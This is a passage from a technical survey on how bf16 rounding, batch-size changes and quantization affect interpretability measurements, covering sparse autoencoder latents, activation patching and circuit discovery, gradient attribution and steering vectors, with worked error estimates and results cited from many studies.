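No published study appears to have counted how many latents switch on or off when only the batch size changes, or when only the format changes from fp32 to bf16. The closest measurement is in *Gemma Scope*, where Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders in fp32, then ran both the language model and the autoencoders in fp32 and in bf16. For each format, they plotted the average number of active latents against how much the model's predictions worsened when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activation. The curves hardly differed, and the researchers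 concluded that bf16 has a negligible effect.

That conclusion holds for averages. If noise switches one latent off and another on, the number of active latents stays the same, and the reconstruction may be about as good. Many individual latents could therefore switch while the curves stay similar, just as a probe's accuracy can stay the same while its individual predictions change.

Duan's 8-bit result supports the same conclusion for single latents. Rounding all the weights to 8 bits left 99.1% of Gemma's active latents with a correlation above 0.9. Serving noise should leave at least as many if it changes the activations less than rounding does, which seems likely for dense models. For mixture-of-experts models, changing the GPU or engine can sometimes have a larger effect than quantization, so the comparison may fail.

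The closest evidence on how well exact sets of active latents match between runs is Khatri's comparison of nearest-neighbour lists, which overlapped by 95% between bf16 runs. A TopK autoencoder does something similar when it selects the k latents whose encoder rows best match the activation. Noise moved both the activations and their neighbours in Khatri's comparison, but encoder rows are fixed, so the overlap for TopK latents could be higher. It could also be lower if more latents have values close to the cutoff.

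A researcher could measure the switch rate directly with little work by recording activations for the same tokens at two batch sizes, passing both sets through one autoencoder in fp32, and counting the latents that are on in one set and off in the other. The same recordings give e_i·δ for every latent, so they would also show whether the formula with ρ predicts the count.

### Single tokens, exact sets and averages

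Until someone makes that measurement, the size of the margin is the best guide to which conclusions are safe. Statements that a feature is on or off at a single token are the least safe when the feature's input is close to its threshold. "The deception feature did not fire here" is weak evidence if the latent's input was 0.495 and its threshold 0.5. Reporting the input along with the output makes such cases visible. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a monitor that reads the input directly is a linear probe, and its score changes continuously.

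Exact sets of active latents are even more fragile, because a single switch changes them. If switches are independent and S is the expected number of switches per token, the chance that a token's set stays identical is about e^(−S). With S = 0.3, this is 74% for one token but only 5% for ten tokens in a row. The overlap between the sets remains high, at about 1 − S/L when L latents are active, which is 99.5% for L = 62 and S = 0.3. Comparing sets by their overlap is therefore much safer than requiring them to match exactly.

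The set of active latents also changes for reasons unrelated to rounding. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun switched off. The researchers had expected the latents for "shovel" to stay on and others for "yellow" to switch on as well.

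Bolik and colleagues then looked at the inputs of the lost latents. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of those that had been active in earlier layers had inputs near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. The added adjective had mostly weakened these latents' signals without reversing them. A set of active latents doesn't show this distinction, because it leaves out latents with inputs just below the threshold as well as those with strongly negative inputs. The effect of changing the text also helps in judging how much of a difference between sets could come from noise. If a study finds that two sets overlap by only 60%, serving noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

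Noise is much less likely to switch off a strongly active latent. If the threshold is 0.5 and the latent's input is 10, noise would have to lower the input by 9.5 to switch it off. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, so serving noise should rarely change the interpretation, although it may reorder texts with nearly equal activations. With TopK, latents far above the cutoff are similarly unlikely to switch off.

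Averages over many tokens are also safe because switches in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and noise switches it off at about 20 of them and on at about 20 others. The total typically changes by about √40, or 6, so the firing rate moves from 1% to 0.994% or 1.006%. Cancellation helps less with rare latents. If a latent fires on only 10 tokens, mostly weakly, two or three switches can change its firing rate by a quarter. A change of format or GPU can also shift a latent's input in the same direction on many tokens, and the resulting switches do not cancel.

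Switches matter most when researchers replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. If a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5, crossing it adds or removes 0.5 times the latent's decoder direction, even if rounding moved its input by only 0.001. In a TopK autoencoder, a switch replaces one latent's decoder direction with another's. Later layers receive the whole jump, so two runs of the same intervention can differ by much more than the original serving noise.

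## Activation patching: when an effect is too small to trust

Activation patching subtracts one run's output from another's, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders compare a number with a threshold. The difference between the two outputs is often much smaller than the outputs themselves. Suppose a model gives the right answer a logit of 20.3, and patching one attention head lowers it by 0.04. That change is 0.2% of the logit, but neighbouring bf16 values at that size are 0.6% apart. A model has thousands of heads, neurons and connections, and most of them have small effects, so a study that ranks them all is mostly comparing effects about this small.

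### The error of a difference

The patched and unpatched runs each have a numerical error in their logit difference (LD). Let σ be the standard deviation of that error, and ρ the correlation between the two runs' errors. Subtracting one run from the other cancels whatever error they share:

variance of the effect's error = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the effect has an error of 1.41σ, more than either run has alone. At ρ = 0.5 the error is σ, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 0.45σ.

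A researcher can raise ρ by running both passes in the same batch shape. The kernels then add numbers in the same order, so every activation the patch cannot affect, such as those in earlier layers, is bit-identical in both runs. After the patch, the runs process slightly different numbers, which may round differently, so ρ stays below 1. The simplest way to match the shapes is to put the unpatched prompt and its patched copies in one batch, because most kernels process all rows of a batch the same way.

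Patched and unpatched runs at different batch sizes share only the error that doesn't depend on batch size. This happens when an experimenter saves time by running the unpatched prompt once, storing its logit difference, and then running thousands of patches at another batch size. For Gemma-3-4B, the earlier estimates of the squared errors (0.07 shared and 0.12 batch-dependent) would make ρ about 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or 0.4, if the errors reach the output in the same proportions.

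An error in the stored run also shifts every effect by the same amount. If the stored logit difference is 0.1 too low, every effect is 0.1 too high, and hundreds of irrelevant components seem to have a small positive effect. The shift does not change the ranking of the components or the differences between their effects.

The two runs can also use different attention implementations. Fused kernels never store the full matrix of attention weights, so a researcher who wants to patch those weights needs an unfused implementation. Wu and Xu found that in fp32 the two implementations agree to within 0.0001 in every logit. The implementations differ by more than that in bf16, so both runs should use the same one even if the patch affects only one run.

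To see how much noise remains, the researcher has to measure the whole effect, patched and unpatched, in two different shapes. The same measurements give ρ for the batch-dependent errors. If the unpatched logit difference typically changes by d between the shapes and the effect by D, then

ρ = 1 − D² / (2d²)

With d = 0.25 and D = 0.1, for example, ρ is 0.92. No published patching study appears to report this number.

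### Logits in steps of 0.125

Storing the logits in bf16 limits how small an effect a researcher can see, even if the rest of the forward pass is exact. Between 16 and 32, bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding moves a logit by up to 0.0625 in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.125/√12, or 0.036. A patching effect combines four logits, two from each run, so with unrelated errors

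error of the effect = √4 × 0.036 = 0.072 logits

Suppose the logit difference changes by 4 between the clean and corrupted prompts. The error is 1.8% of that gap. A component responsible for 1% of the gap has an effect of 0.04, about half the error, so it cannot be detected on a single prompt.

If a patch lowers one logit from 20.24 to 20.20, both values round to 20.25 and the measured effect is 0. If it lowers the logit from 20.34 to 20.30, the values round to 20.375 and 20.25, so the measured effect is 0.125, about three times the true one. If the logits fall at random positions between the representable values, the second outcome occurs on about a third of prompts (0.04/0.125 = 32%), so an average over many prompts can recover the true effect of 0.04 even though no single prompt can.

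Averaging over 100 prompts divides the error by ten, to 0.007, if the errors are independent. This makes the 1% component clearly visible. But prompts from a rigid template may have nearly equal logits that round the same way, in which case averaging helps less.

The last rounding is easy to avoid. A researcher can convert the final normalised activation x to fp32, along with the output vectors u_A and u_B that the model uses to score the two answer tokens, and compute (u_A − u_B)·x. This leaves only the noise already present in x.

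A large offset shared by all logits makes bf16 rounding coarser, though it would be harmless in exact arithmetic. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case in the small model Pythia-70M. Its median logit is 1061, where bf16 values are 8 apart, but its top two logits typically differ by only 0.73. Running the model in bf16 raises its prediction loss from 4.55 to 6.68, while using bf16 weights with fp32 arithmetic gives a loss of 4.56. Subtracting one logit from another removes the offset but not the error from rounding each logit to bf16.

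### Normalised effects and small gaps

To compare prompts, researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. The division scales the error as well. If the three runs have unrelated errors of equal size, s is the error of the effect before division and r is the true normalised effect, then

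error of the normalised effect ≈ s × √(1 − r + r²) / gap

The square root lies between 0.87 and 1 for any r from 0 to 1, so the relative error depends mainly on the size of the gap. An error of 0.072 logits is 1.8% of a gap of 4, 7% of a gap of 1 and 29% of a gap of 0.25. At the smallest gaps, the denominator is so uncertain that the formula understates the error.

One remedy is to drop prompts with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this before scoring patches in Qwen2.5-7B, and in one task the filter kept 229 of 256 prompt pairs. The result then applies only to prompts on which the model clearly distinguishes the clean version from the corrupted one.

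Another remedy is to average first and then divide. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) computes normalised measures only as a ratio of means. Suppose that a component has no effect, 99 prompts have gaps of 4, and one prompt has a gap of 0.25. If rounding adds a single step of 0.125 to the measured effect on that last prompt, its normalised effect is 50%. The average of the 100 ratios is then 0.5%, half of what a component with a real effect of 1% would show. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead gives 0.125/396.25, or 0.03%.

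### Measured noise floors

Rounding the final logits is only part of the noise. Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Context Attention*, measured how much the batch shape moves a difference between two logits. Their method answers multiple-choice questions about long novels by reading many short spans. It scores an option by its log-probability minus that of "Unsure", which equals a logit difference. They ran Qwen3-4B in bf16 with eight sequences per batch and with one:

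| Comparison | Questions | Median change in score | 90th percentile | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 against batch of 1 | 225 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| Batch of 8, repeated | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The batch shape also changed five or six of the 225 answers, depending on how the method chose each answer. If a patching study ran the unpatched prompt alone and the patched prompts in batches of eight, changes of this size could appear even if the patches did nothing. The median change is 6% of a 4-logit gap. Patching on short prompts may be less noisy, because these sequences were typically thousands of tokens long and varied in length. The method also adds two scores for each option, so if the comparison used the sums, the noise in a single logit difference would be smaller.

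If the changes follow a normal distribution, a median of 0.25 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.37. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an effect to be three times its standard error, assuming independent errors and the same true effect on every prompt.

| Component's share of a 4-logit gap | Effect in logits | Prompts needed with an error of 0.072 | Prompts needed with an error of 0.37 |
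|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 30 | 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 2,900 | 77,000 |

The measured effects of strong components can therefore be trusted even with mismatched batches. On a single prompt with an error of 0.37, the effect has the wrong sign 0.3% of the time for a component that accounts for a quarter of the gap, and 46% of the time for one that accounts for 1%. The order of two weak components is just as unreliable.

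Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured a noise floor for patching. Yavuz asked small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar), then replaced the activations of 12 feed-forward neurons at the last token with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models usually began to answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz measured the effect of patching each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons as the drop in the margin, logit(Scar) − logit(Simba). Every batch contained an unpatched copy of the prompt, so the patched and unpatched runs had the same shape.

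Yavuz ran the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, in bf16 because GPU memory was limited. For 30 subsets per question, Yavuz repeated the measurement with another batch size and without reusing stored keys and values. The largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. That is well below the 1.75 that Eltahir and colleagues found for scores from single runs. A smaller discrepancy is expected if shared errors cancel, but the models and prompt lengths also differ.

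The main result is far above this floor. Patching all 12 neurons flipped the preferred answer on 28 of 32 questions, counted across the three models, and typically moved the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped it.

Interactions between neurons are harder to measure, because they are differences between effects. For neurons i and j,

interaction = effect(i and j together) − effect(i) − effect(j)

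The interaction combines four margins, or eight logits, so rounding the logits alone gives an error of √8 × 0.036 = 0.10. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the noise floor. A typical patch moved the margin by about 8 logits, so the first limit was about 0.4, while the second was between 0.375 and 1.5. In the noisiest model, an interaction worth nearly a fifth of the whole effect could therefore go uncounted. Yavuz found 4, 7 and 11 interacting pairs in the three models, out of about 700 in each, so the neurons' effects roughly add up, though Yavuz notes that bf16 noise may hide smaller interactions.

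Exact ties between the two answers are frequent in bf16, and Yavuz at first counted them as flips when searching for the smallest subsets of neurons that change an answer. After Yavuz corrected this, the number of questions for which two non-overlapping subsets each flip Qwen3-1.7B's answer fell from four to three out of ten, and three of the smallest subsets changed in size.

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, or about 2% per neuron. The bf16 logits were too coarse to measure the neurons one at a time, so Yavuz reran the experiment in fp32. The effects were then almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted beyond the threshold.

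### Reproducible rounding errors

A measurement can repeat exactly and still consist mostly of rounding. Zhu fine-tuned a model separately on different tasks and then added the weight changes for two tasks, A and B, to the original model. To see what each block contributes to the interaction between the tasks, Zhu gave the same input to four versions of the block and computed

G = F_merged − F_A − F_B + F_original

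In bf16, the size of G was nearly the same across all task pairs and prompt types, which looked like a general law. When Zhu recomputed G in fp32 on the same inputs, its size fell to 14% to 23% of the bf16 value. The bf16 and fp32 results also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.15 to 0.24 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Zhu concludes that 75% to 90% of the bf16 estimate came from rounding, mostly of the weights.

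This error comes from the number format, not from changes in the batch, so repeated runs agree. Zhu required four identical runs to match bit for bit, which cannot reveal the error. A second check can detect it by shifting each of the four stored activations by half a rounding step and following the shifts through the subtraction in 64-bit arithmetic. The check rejects any layer where the measured difference is smaller than the resulting error.

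Paired contrasts were still reliable, according to Zhu, because the rounding error is about the same in every condition and cancels when a researcher subtracts one condition from another. Ratios were distorted, because a large error common to both numbers pulls their ratio towards 1. Two pairs of tasks differed by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.15 in bf16, but by 1.8 to 1.9 in fp32.

### Edges near a pruning cutoff

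Automated circuit discovery turns effects into yes-or-no decisions. A widely used algorithm, ACDC, patches one edge (a connection between two components) at a time and removes it if the output changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold may be in the circuit in one run and not in the next. ACDC tests each edge without any edges it has already removed, so one changed decision can change later ones.

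Activation patching can fail when numerical error is larger than most of the effects it measures. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rounded all of GPT-2's weights and activations to 8 bits, a far larger change than serving noise. They then used ACDC to look for the circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. The AUROC for picking out the circuit's edges fell from 0.98 to 0.53, about the same as guessing.

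Some small changes were below the smallest step of the 8-bit format and became zero. Others were lost when the model added them to much larger numbers in the residual stream. This second kind of loss also occurs in bf16, but only when the two numbers differ much more in size.

Wang and colleagues restored the AUROC to 0.96 by computing only the tested attention head in fp32, while keeping the other heads at 8 bits and the remaining components in bf16. The formula for ρ suggests that this works because errors in components that the patch does not change are similar in both runs and mostly cancel, whereas errors in the tested head can erase the change being measured.

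Other tools set the cutoff differently. By default, circuit-tracer keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the edges that account for 98%, according to its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Because the edge percentage is so high, the last edges kept are likely to be weak and only slightly stronger than the first ones dropped. Noise in other edges can also move the cutoff, as with a TopK autoencoder.

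Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids a cutoff by scoring every edge by its average effect and comparing two circuits by the rank correlation of their edges. The ranking is still affected by noise. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges, and if most of them have tiny effects, the correlation depends heavily on the order of weak edges, which low precision cannot resolve. Sun found no perfect correlations between different kinds of addition problem and takes this as a sign that no two kinds use identical circuits, but noise in the weak edges alone could also make the correlations imperfect.

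The choice of prompts probably changes circuits more than rounding does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that an edge's importance varies from input to input even with exact patching, so a different sample of prompts can move edges across the cutoff. It raises the possibility that a stable core remains while other edges change. Earlier work found that new samples from the same set of prompts produced significantly different circuits, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) then proposed a more stable way to score edges. Neither study isolates serving noise, but rounding and sampling should both affect the edges nearest the cutoff first.

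### Gradient-based estimates

Patching every component separately takes many forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

estimated effect = (a_source − a_own) · ∂LD/∂a

Here a_own is the activation in the run under study and a_source is its replacement. Yavuz used such estimates to shortlist 300 neurons per question, then patched each one to measure its real effect.

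The estimate never subtracts one run's logits from another's, so steps of 0.125 do not limit it. It can still lose precision when the two activations are nearly equal, and it depends on a gradient that may be much more sensitive to rounding than the logits are. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, compared bf16 and fp32 gradients in Google's Gemma-4-12B. In the upper third of the layers they agreed closely, with a cosine of at least 0.96. In the lowest layers, agreement depended on the prompt:

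| Prompt | Median cosine between bf16 and fp32 gradients, lowest layers |
|---|---|
| Text, 200–350 tokens | about 0.7 |
| Text, about 730 tokens | 0.48 |
| Text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.13 |
| Medical images and text, 2,400–3,600 tokens | about 0 |

The cause was the difference in the bf16 activations, not rounding in the gradient calculation. When Lee calculated the gradient in fp32 from activations recorded in bf16, the result matched the bf16 gradient almost exactly. The bf16 activations differed from the fp32 ones by only 0.3% to 1.3%, but that was enough to change the gradient completely.

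Lee then added random relative noise to the fp32 activations on image prompts. Noise of one part in a million had no effect, but at one part in 10,000 only 3 of 10 gradients kept a cosine above 0.9 with the original gradient. At one part in 1,000, half had a negative cosine. Gradients on long text prompts tolerated noise of one part in 10,000 (cosines of 0.91 to 0.99), but not bf16 errors.

Lee did not test changes in batch size. The 0.5% shift that Khatri measured in bf16 for an earlier model, Gemma-3-4B, could disturb such gradients as much as a change of format does. The shift in fp32 is within the range that Lee found harmless.

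Lee was studying gradients for fine-tuning, but on image prompts also traced the disagreement to the gradients of the hidden activations. Attribution patching multiplies these gradients by the change in activation. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.96 at layer 21 to 0.2 at layer 17. Other models may be less sensitive, since Qwen3.8-27B had cosine similarities of 0.67 to 0.93 on the same image prompts.

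Summing gradients over ten image prompts did not remove the error. The bf16 and fp32 sums had a cosine similarity of 0.08. Gradients from different prompts were almost perpendicular, so the signal grew no faster than the noise. Summing helps only when the prompts share the effect the researcher is looking for.

Even an accurate gradient may predict a patch's effect badly, because its predictions are reliable only for very small changes. Lee moved the weights a short distance along the fp32 gradient, and on three of five prompts the loss fell by at most 18% of the predicted amount. Wang and colleagues found that edge attribution patching reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the task where ACDC reached 0.98. Gradients are therefore safer for shortlisting components than for deciding the sign or rank of a weak component's effect.

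### Precision settings in common tools

Some tools warn about these problems in their documentation. Bergson is a program that uses gradients to trace a model's behaviour back to training examples. Its *Numerical Stability* page warns that some models give different gradients for an example when it is batched with others, and attributes this to optimised attention kernels. Bergson includes a test that finds which settings a model needs. For a one-billion-parameter model, processing 500 documents took 46 seconds in bf16, 54 in bf16 with unoptimised attention, and 141 in full fp32 with unoptimised attention.

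A faster fp32 setting took 54 seconds, but it uses TF32, which rounds the inputs of each multiplication on the GPU to 10 fraction bits. The resulting errors are about as large as in fp16 and exceed the error of one part in 10,000 that broke most of Lee's gradients on image prompts. Lee and Zhu both turned TF32 off.

TransformerLens, a common library for patching, loads models in fp32 by default. Its source listing, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, suggests bf16 or fp16 only when the model does not fit in memory. By default, the library also rewrites the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to interpret, and one step removes the offset shared by all logits. But at reduced precision, the listing recommends loading the weights unprocessed, presumably because rounding the rewritten weights adds new errors. This leaves the offset in place, so a researcher working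 in bf16 should compute the logit difference in fp32 from the final activation.

TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends higher precision for mixture-of-experts models because small numerical errors can change which experts the router selects. A patch can also change the selection if it raises an unselected expert's router score above a selected one's. The measured effect then includes the full difference between the two experts' outputs.

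Circuit-tracer, by contrast, loads each model in that model's default format, which is often bf16. A researcher who switches between the two tools without setting the format may therefore get a different ranking of weak components from the same model and prompts.

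## Steering: when the intervention still has the same outcome

Numerical noise can enter a steering experiment through the activations used to compute the vector, the addition of that vector to the model's activations, and the text generation that follows. Averaging removes most of the noise from the vector, but rounding can erase small changes during the addition, and two generated texts can diverge no matter how accurate the vector is.

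### Extracting the vector

Researchers commonly compute v from N contrast pairs. Each pair has one activation h⁺ from a text that shows the behaviour and one activation h⁻ from a text that shows the opposite:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

If each activation contains unrelated noise of length s, each difference contains noise of about √2·s, and averaging divides it by √N:

error in v ≈ √2·s / √N

Suppose the activations have length 100, the noise has length 1 and v has length 10. With one pair, the error in v has length 1.4, or 14% of v. With 250 pairs, it has length 0.09, or 0.9% of v. Even if that whole error is at right angles to v, the cosine between the noisy and exact vectors is 0.99996.

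The choice of pairs matters far more than numerical noise. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed steering vectors for 36 datasets and compared the vector from all 500 pairs with vectors from random subsets. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. A cosine of c corresponds to a perpendicular error of √(1/c² − 1) times the vector's length, so 0.95 means an error of 33%. Vectors from fresh pairs would probably agree less, because these subsets came from the same 500 pairs.

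Subtracting h⁻ from h⁺ also removes any error that the two activations share. Averaging over more pairs does not remove the remaining quantization error, and the same is true of any average over texts.

Averaging reduces noise less when a few tokens have much longer activations than the rest. Makarov's *One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that the activation of a text's first token had a median length of 4,146 in the model Granite-3.1-2B, compared with 14.4 for other tokens. Noise of 1% on that first token would have a length of 41, nearly three times that of an ordinary activation. In an average over 100 tokens, it would contribute 0.41, or 2.9% of an ordinary activation. Makarov leaves out the first token because it would otherwise dominate the vector itself.

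### Adding the vector

After adding αv to h, the program rounds the result to the model's number format. Between 256 and 512, bf16 values are 2 apart, so if a coordinate of h is 300 and αv adds 0.9, the sum rounds back to 300. If the coordinate is 1.5, the sum is 2.4, which rounds to 2.40625, a change close to the intended 0.9. In general, rounding erases any addition smaller than about 0.2% of a bf16 coordinate's value, while one larger than 0.4% always changes the coordinate.

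Averaging over many prompts can recover a small patching effect, but averaging over tokens does not recover a steering push lost to rounding. Each stored activation is already a representable value, so a push of 0.9 disappears at every token where the coordinate lies between 256 and 512, and a push of 1.1 always becomes 2. Splitting the push across layers makes the loss worse. If nothing else changes a coordinate of 300, adding 0.9 at each of four layers leaves it at 300, while adding 3.6 once raises it to 304.

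Few coordinates are that large. In an activation with 4,096 entries and length 100, a typical coordinate is about 1.6. A steering vector a tenth as long as the activation changes a typical coordinate by 0.16, or 20 rounding steps, and the rounding error is about 1.4% of the steering vector. If the vector is a thousandth as long as the activation, the typical change is 0.0016, which is lost to rounding wherever the coordinate is above 0.5.

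Makarov computes the push in fp32 but adds it in the model's own format, so the push is accurate but the sum is still rounded. A researcher can measure the applied push by subtracting the stored activation before the addition from the one after it, in fp32, and comparing the difference with the intended push, αv. If a few very large coordinates make up much of the vector, the applied push may point in a different direction from αv.

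A serving engine can also drop the intervention. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), which ran steering inside vLLM, warns that the engine leaves out the steering vector when it recomputes stored keys and values. Engines recompute them when memory runs short, so other users' requests could affect how much of a text is processed with steering.

### Typical strengths compared with the noise

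Papers usually report α in raw units, which are hard to compare because activations get longer as models grow, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead divides the length of the push by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / (typical ‖h‖)

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the steering intervention to the norm of each token's activation.

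Measurements in *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) show how large η can be. Bhandari and Wade steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning, using vectors of length 1, so α is the length of the push. The table gives the range of α in which few or no generations failed, for example by looping or never ending.

| Model | Typical activation length | Usable range of α | Largest η |
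|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 64% down, 85% up |

At these limits, the added steering vector is 15 to 85 times as long as serving noise of 1%. It also has the same direction at every token, while the noise changes from token to token.

Only the part of the noise along v changes the dose. If v has length 1 and the noise is δ, the model receives an effective dose of

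α + v·δ

By the earlier estimate, a direction that carries 10% of the activations' variance receives noise of about 0.32% of their length. For Qwen that is 0.85, so a steering dose of 40 varies by about 2%. The rest of the noise has the same effect as in an unsteered model.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots an outcome R, such as the length of an answer, against α. A small shift in the dose changes the outcome by the shift times the slope of the curve:

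change in R ≈ R′(α) × (v·δ)

Bhandari and Wade found that Qwen's median answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens as α rose from 0 to 40. That is about 1.4 tokens per unit of α, so a shift of 0.85 in α changes the length by about one token.

The same shift matters much more near a collapse. Qwen's generations began to fail at α = 60, the next dose tested. If each prompt has its own collapse point, spread evenly between 40 and 60, noise with a standard deviation of 0.85 at a dose of 50 would move about 3% of prompts across their collapse points, turning normal answers into useless ones or the reverse. This estimate uses the flip-rate formula for probes, with collapse points in place of scores.

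A steep stretch also occurs where a model is undecided between two answers. Raj measures steering by the probability π of one answer relative to the other, computed from their logits z⁺ and z⁻:

π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

The slope of π with respect to the logit difference is π(1 − π). Noise of 0.125 logits changes π by 3 percentage points if the two answers are equally likely, but by only 0.6 points if π is 95%. If the researcher records only which answer is more likely, noise changes the outcome only for prompts where π is close to 50%.

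A small change in the steering coefficient can have little effect on one outcome and a large effect on another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of a personality trait rises, peaks at low to moderate coefficients and then declines. Coherence falls sharply across the whole range. Near the peak, noise in the coefficient should hardly change the trait score but can still change how coherent the text is.

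Behaviour can change steeply at some steering doses, and neither the vector's length nor a straight-line fit shows which ones. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that two traits responded smoothly up to a point, then changed abruptly. A third, eagerness to use tools, got worse at moderate doses and settled into a new stable behaviour at high ones. The vector's length did not predict which pattern would appear. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a proportional, linear response in its own data, so one slope fitted across all doses may be wrong at the dose in use.

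A curve can also be flat because the test can't detect the intervention's effect. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token at each step, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same at every steering strength. Each question takes a single forward pass, so only one token was steered per question. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. Repeating the first test under serving noise would make steering look stable whether or not it was.

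Researchers often pick α by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Picking the strongest dose that still passes a test tends to leave little margin. Raj chose the doses that changed behaviour most while lowering accuracy on three benchmarks by no more than a set number of points, then tested them on new questions. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the non-zero doses still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 72.7% did. Raj varied the questions rather than the arithmetic, but numerical noise could also make a dose fail if it barely passes.

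### Average outcomes and individual texts

Rounding can flip near ties between tokens in steered text, as it does in unsteered text, so an experiment's average can stay stable even if many of its individual texts change. Makarov's experiments show how much the texts can change while the average stays stable. He steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic language and had each continue 3,000 prompts for up to 50 tokens with greedy decoding.

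One experiment compared a plain steering vector with a map that adjusts the push slightly for each token. The map's average push differed from the plain vector by 0.7% to 2.7% of the vector's length. At strength 2, the two methods produced identical text for 54% of prompts in Gemma and 46% in Granite. Average toxicity was 5% higher with the map in Gemma and 1% higher in Granite, but neither difference was statistically significant.

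All runs used batches of 32, so the texts differed because the push changed. That change may still be similar in size to serving noise. If the push is a third as long as the activation, a change of 2.7% of the push is 0.9% of the activation's length.

The average was stable partly because there were 3,000 prompts. For Gemma, the average toxicity was 0.042, and the 95% interval for the difference in toxicity was ±0.0021. With 30 prompts, the interval would be ten times as wide, ±0.021, or half the average toxicity. Bhandari and Wade's length curves use about 10 prompts per dose, so a few changed texts could visibly move a point on a curve.

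The average can also improve while some prompts get worse. Another of Makarov's maps lowered Gemma's average toxicity by 16% compared with the plain vector at strength 2. It lowered the toxicity score by more than 0.05 on 5.9% of prompts and raised it by more than 0.05 on 4.5%.

The effect of steering varies between prompts even without numerical noise. Braun found that steering moves some prompts in the opposite direction to the intended one, and that this happens less for behaviours whose pair differences (h⁺ − h⁻) point in similar directions. A single steered text, or a change in that text between two runs, is therefore weak evidence about whether a vector works.

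### Steering quantized models

Two studies tested steering under quantization, which disturbs most dense models more than ordinary serving noise does. Bhandari and Wade compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They steered sentiment in three models and reasoning length in four, and repeated each test with five samples of contrast pairs and prompts.

Each version of a model used its own vector, computed from its own activations on the same pairs. The 8-bit vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, which correspond to sideways errors of 6% to 15%. The 4-bit vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990, which correspond to errors of 14% to 35%. The largest error is about the size of the one Braun found in a different model when using 150 pairs instead of 500. By the earlier formula, serving noise averaged over 250 pairs would cause an error below 1%.

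For sentiment, Bhandari and Wade compared the versions at matched effect. They found the dose α* at which each version reached the same target level of sentiment, usually half of the largest effect in the 16-bit model, and measured how much accuracy on mathematics problems steering cost at that dose:

cost = accuracy at α = 0 − accuracy at α*

The table shows the performance drop from steering in the quantized version minus the drop in the 16-bit version, in percentage points, with 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean that steering reduced the quantized version's performance less.

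| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
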